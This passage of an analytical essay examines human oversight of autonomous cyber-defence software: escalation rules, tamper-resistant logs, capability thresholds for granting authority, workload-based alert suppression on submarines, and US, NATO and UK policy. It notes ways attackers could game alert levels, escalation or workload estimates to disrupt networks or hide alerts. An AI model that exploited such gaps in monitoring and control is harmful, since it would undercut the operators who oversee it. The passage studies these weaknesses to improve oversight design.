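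Any one of the four conditions is enough to send a decision to a person, so cautious limits on each can together produce many referrals. If each condition independently applied to a tenth of cases, the software would refer about 34% of its decisions (1 − 0.9⁴), which could easily recreate the queue the team had hoped to shorten. Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest monitoring how often the software escalates needlessly and how often it fails to escalate when it should. An attacker could also exploit the rule by working through shared systems, where the software has to wait for approval.

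The proposal depends on the software logging the event, the data it used, its assessment and its action, along with the versions of the model and the rules in force. Cryptographic protection would make the log hard to alter, and outside investigators could then reconstruct the decision. Operators whose networks connect across a border would agree in advance on how to notify each other.

The paper's rules suit its main example poorly. They would let the software isolate the substation's computer network but require a person to authorise physical switching. The software would have to wait for that authorisation even if preventing a blackout meant disconnecting the substation electrically within milliseconds. Protection relays already disconnect faulty equipment that quickly, using settings that engineers have fixed in advance.

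Time limits also need a rule for what happens when they expire. If an isolation expires at three in the morning and nobody renews it, the software must either risk reconnecting an infected machine or risk leaving a harmless one cut off. Whoever writes the envelope has to choose, and the better choice differs between a laptop and a hospital server.

Yazdinejad and colleagues expect responsibility to be spread among designers, vendors, the organisations that deploy the software and the people who operate it. The Cipher Brief article similarly argues that responsibility moves to developers, testers, commanders and policymakers when an operator can't really check a decision. With so many people responsible, each can blame the others. Requiring one named official to approve in advance what the software may do would help, although that official would need enough information to judge it. An advance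 decision can affect far more actions than the approval of a single action, as the FBI's default search setting did, so a mistake in it can do more damage.

The substation scenario is deliberately simplified, and nobody has shown that an envelope would have improved the outcome of a real attack. Yazdinejad and colleagues acknowledge that most current systems follow fixed rules under human oversight, and that fully autonomous ones are largely conceptual or at an early stage.

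### Thresholds for authority

An envelope sets out what software may do, but not how capable or trustworthy it must be first. In their 2023 report for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, Lohn and colleagues recommended that policymakers set the level of capability and trustworthiness an autonomous defence agent must reach before it may take decisions of a given risk. Several of the 23 experts they interviewed suggested a scale like the one for driverless cars. At the time, companies decided how much autonomy their systems had, and trade secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge whether that autonomy was justified.

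Lohn and colleagues observe that even human defenders rarely have complete freedom to act without approval. An agent could therefore start with no more authority than a junior analyst and gain more as its record improved.

The report gives no numbers, and suitable ones would be hard to verify. A team would have to see about 300 correct containments in a row to verify a precision of 99%, and about 3,000 to verify 99.9%. The most dangerous actions would require the strongest evidence, and most of that evidence would have to come from test networks, where agents may behave differently. The comparison with cars is also imperfect, because agents on a network face attackers who are trying to make them fail, and cars rarely do.

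The thresholds might vary with the threat, as the US military's DEFCON alert levels do. During a wave of attacks, alerts are more likely to be real and delays do more harm, so it makes sense to give software more freedom. But a wrong action may also do more damage in a crisis, especially if it disrupts a hospital or alarms another government. An attacker could also launch many conspicuous but harmless attacks to raise the alert level, then provoke the less restricted software into disrupting the network it protects.

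### Adjusting alerts to the operator's workload

Rules that send difficult decisions to a person work only if the person has time to make them. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating workload on a submarine from data the vessel already records, because body-worn sensors would be impractical on watch. An open torpedo tube, more than 15 nearby contacts or at least three manoeuvres in the past hour would each indicate a high workload. Running deep would usually indicate a low one.

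When the workload was high, the software would hold back low-value alerts, such as notices about outdated printer software, but still show signs of a serious intrusion. It would separately estimate the submarine's exposure to attack, mainly from whether it was communicating with the outside world. The sailor would see more alerts than usual during a quiet communications session and fewer while evading a torpedo with no outside connection. If workload and exposure were both high, whether to show an alert would depend on its importance and on whether staff on shore could help.

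The log of hidden alerts and the occasional forced reviews are meant to catch the software's mistakes, but the reviews would do so slowly when real attacks are rare. Suppose the software hides 1,000 alerts a week, five of them real, and the sailor reviews a random 50. The chance of seeing at least one real alert is about 23% in any week, and it would take about 12 weeks for the cumulative chance to reach 95%. The reviews would also have to include alerts from busy periods, which the software is most likely to have hidden.

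Nobody has tested the design. Its central claim is that data about the vessel predict how well people review alerts. Conklin and colleagues call this a hypothesis and say that the limits need calibration against real records. The data measure how busy the whole control room is, so they could indicate a heavy workload while the sailor watching the security display is idle.

An attacker who could influence the workload estimate might be able to hide alerts. Conklin and colleagues leave out the volume of non-cyber alerts partly for this reason, but elsewhere they include "the alert volume itself" among the inputs. The risk would be greater in an ordinary security operations centre, where alerts create most of the workload and an attacker can trigger more of them.

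### What official rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons does not apply to cyber operations. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The first version (Department of Defense, 2012) had a similar exclusion. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) noted the exclusion when the new version appeared.

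The directive normally requires senior approval before an autonomous drone that chooses and bombs a power station is developed, and again before it is deployed, but it does not require this approval for software that chooses and disables the same station's computers. The software is exempt only from this directive's requirements, so the law of war and commanders' orders still apply.

Even for weapons, the directive requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each shot. Some weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks do not need the senior review, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. The Pentagon has therefore accepted a version of the argument from speed for physical defence, but with a supervisor who can step in.

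Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive is more flexible than that about human judgment, and it doesn't cover cyber capabilities.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, discussed the disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. The directive's exclusion for cyber capabilities may have changed since then.

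The memorandum covers AI in cyber operations by national security agencies. It requires their AI to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor the system and take corrective action. An agency could meet this requirement by supervising automatic actions and reversing mistakes, without approving anything beforehand. The memorandum also replaced the previous administration's policy and ordered new rules for AI in national security systems. These rules are to include a classified annex, so outsiders may not be able to see all the limits.

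In July 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, issued an instruction requiring tests of certain military cyber capabilities. The instruction doesn't change the NSA's authority to test its own cyber intelligence tools. Testing can show whether a tool works as intended, but doesn't determine who must approve the tool's use.

In 2021, NATO members adopted principles for the responsible use of AI, which include the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. In its 2022 policy, the UK Ministry of Defence calls for human involvement that suits the context when weapons select and attack targets. Neither document lists which defensive or offensive cyber actions need approval, though classified orders may be more specific.
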